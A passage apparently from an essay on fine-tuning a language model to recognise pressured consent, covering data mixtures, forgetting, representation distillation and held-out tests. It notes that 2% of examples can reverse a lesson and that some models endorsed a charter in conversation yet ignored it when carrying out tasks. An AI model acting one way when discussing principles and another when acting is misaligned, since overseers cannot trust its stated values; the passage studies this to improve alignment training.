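The rest of the fine-tuning data needs checking too. In Baines and colleagues' game, 2% of examples were enough to reverse a lesson. In a general collection of conversations, at least 2% could easily show an assistant treating a reluctant "yes" as settled, for example by helping a manager press an employee into weekend work. Contrasting cases may also carry a risk, because they differ most from the model's current predictions, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* associates such examples with reversion. Keeping some of the original safety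 data in the mixture is a sensible precaution.

If the model seems to represent the concept only weakly, it should be trained on documents before the cases. The documents could include patients' complaints, court judgments and accounts by people who agreed to something because they saw no alternative. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that worked examples are more effective than general descriptions. Like Tice and colleagues, they mixed their documents with an equal amount of earlier training text, which helps limit forgetting.

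Representation distillation would be the method to choose if the model handled pressure well within medicine and within employment but could not connect the two. Yang and Park's evidence for it comes from cities on a map and invented people, so applying it to a moral concept would itself be an experiment.

The last step is to test the model on cases unlike those in training. The lesson should leave out one kind of pressure, perhaps fear of deportation, so that the test can include it. Other test cases should combine subjects, such as a patient who owes her surgeon money. The developer should test the model's actions as well as its judgments, for instance by having it book operations for a clinic that loses income with every cancellation. Correct opinions about consent would not be enough, because Baines and colleagues' models could endorse a charter in conversation and ignore it when carrying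 out tasks.

The developer could measure how much the lesson contributed by comparing the taught model with a copy trained for just as long on unrelated documents. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance. If the taught model passed the tests on familiar kinds of pressure but failed those on deportation, the developer would have a reason to move down the table and try a longer lesson at a higher learning rate, checking after each attempt what else the model had forgotten.
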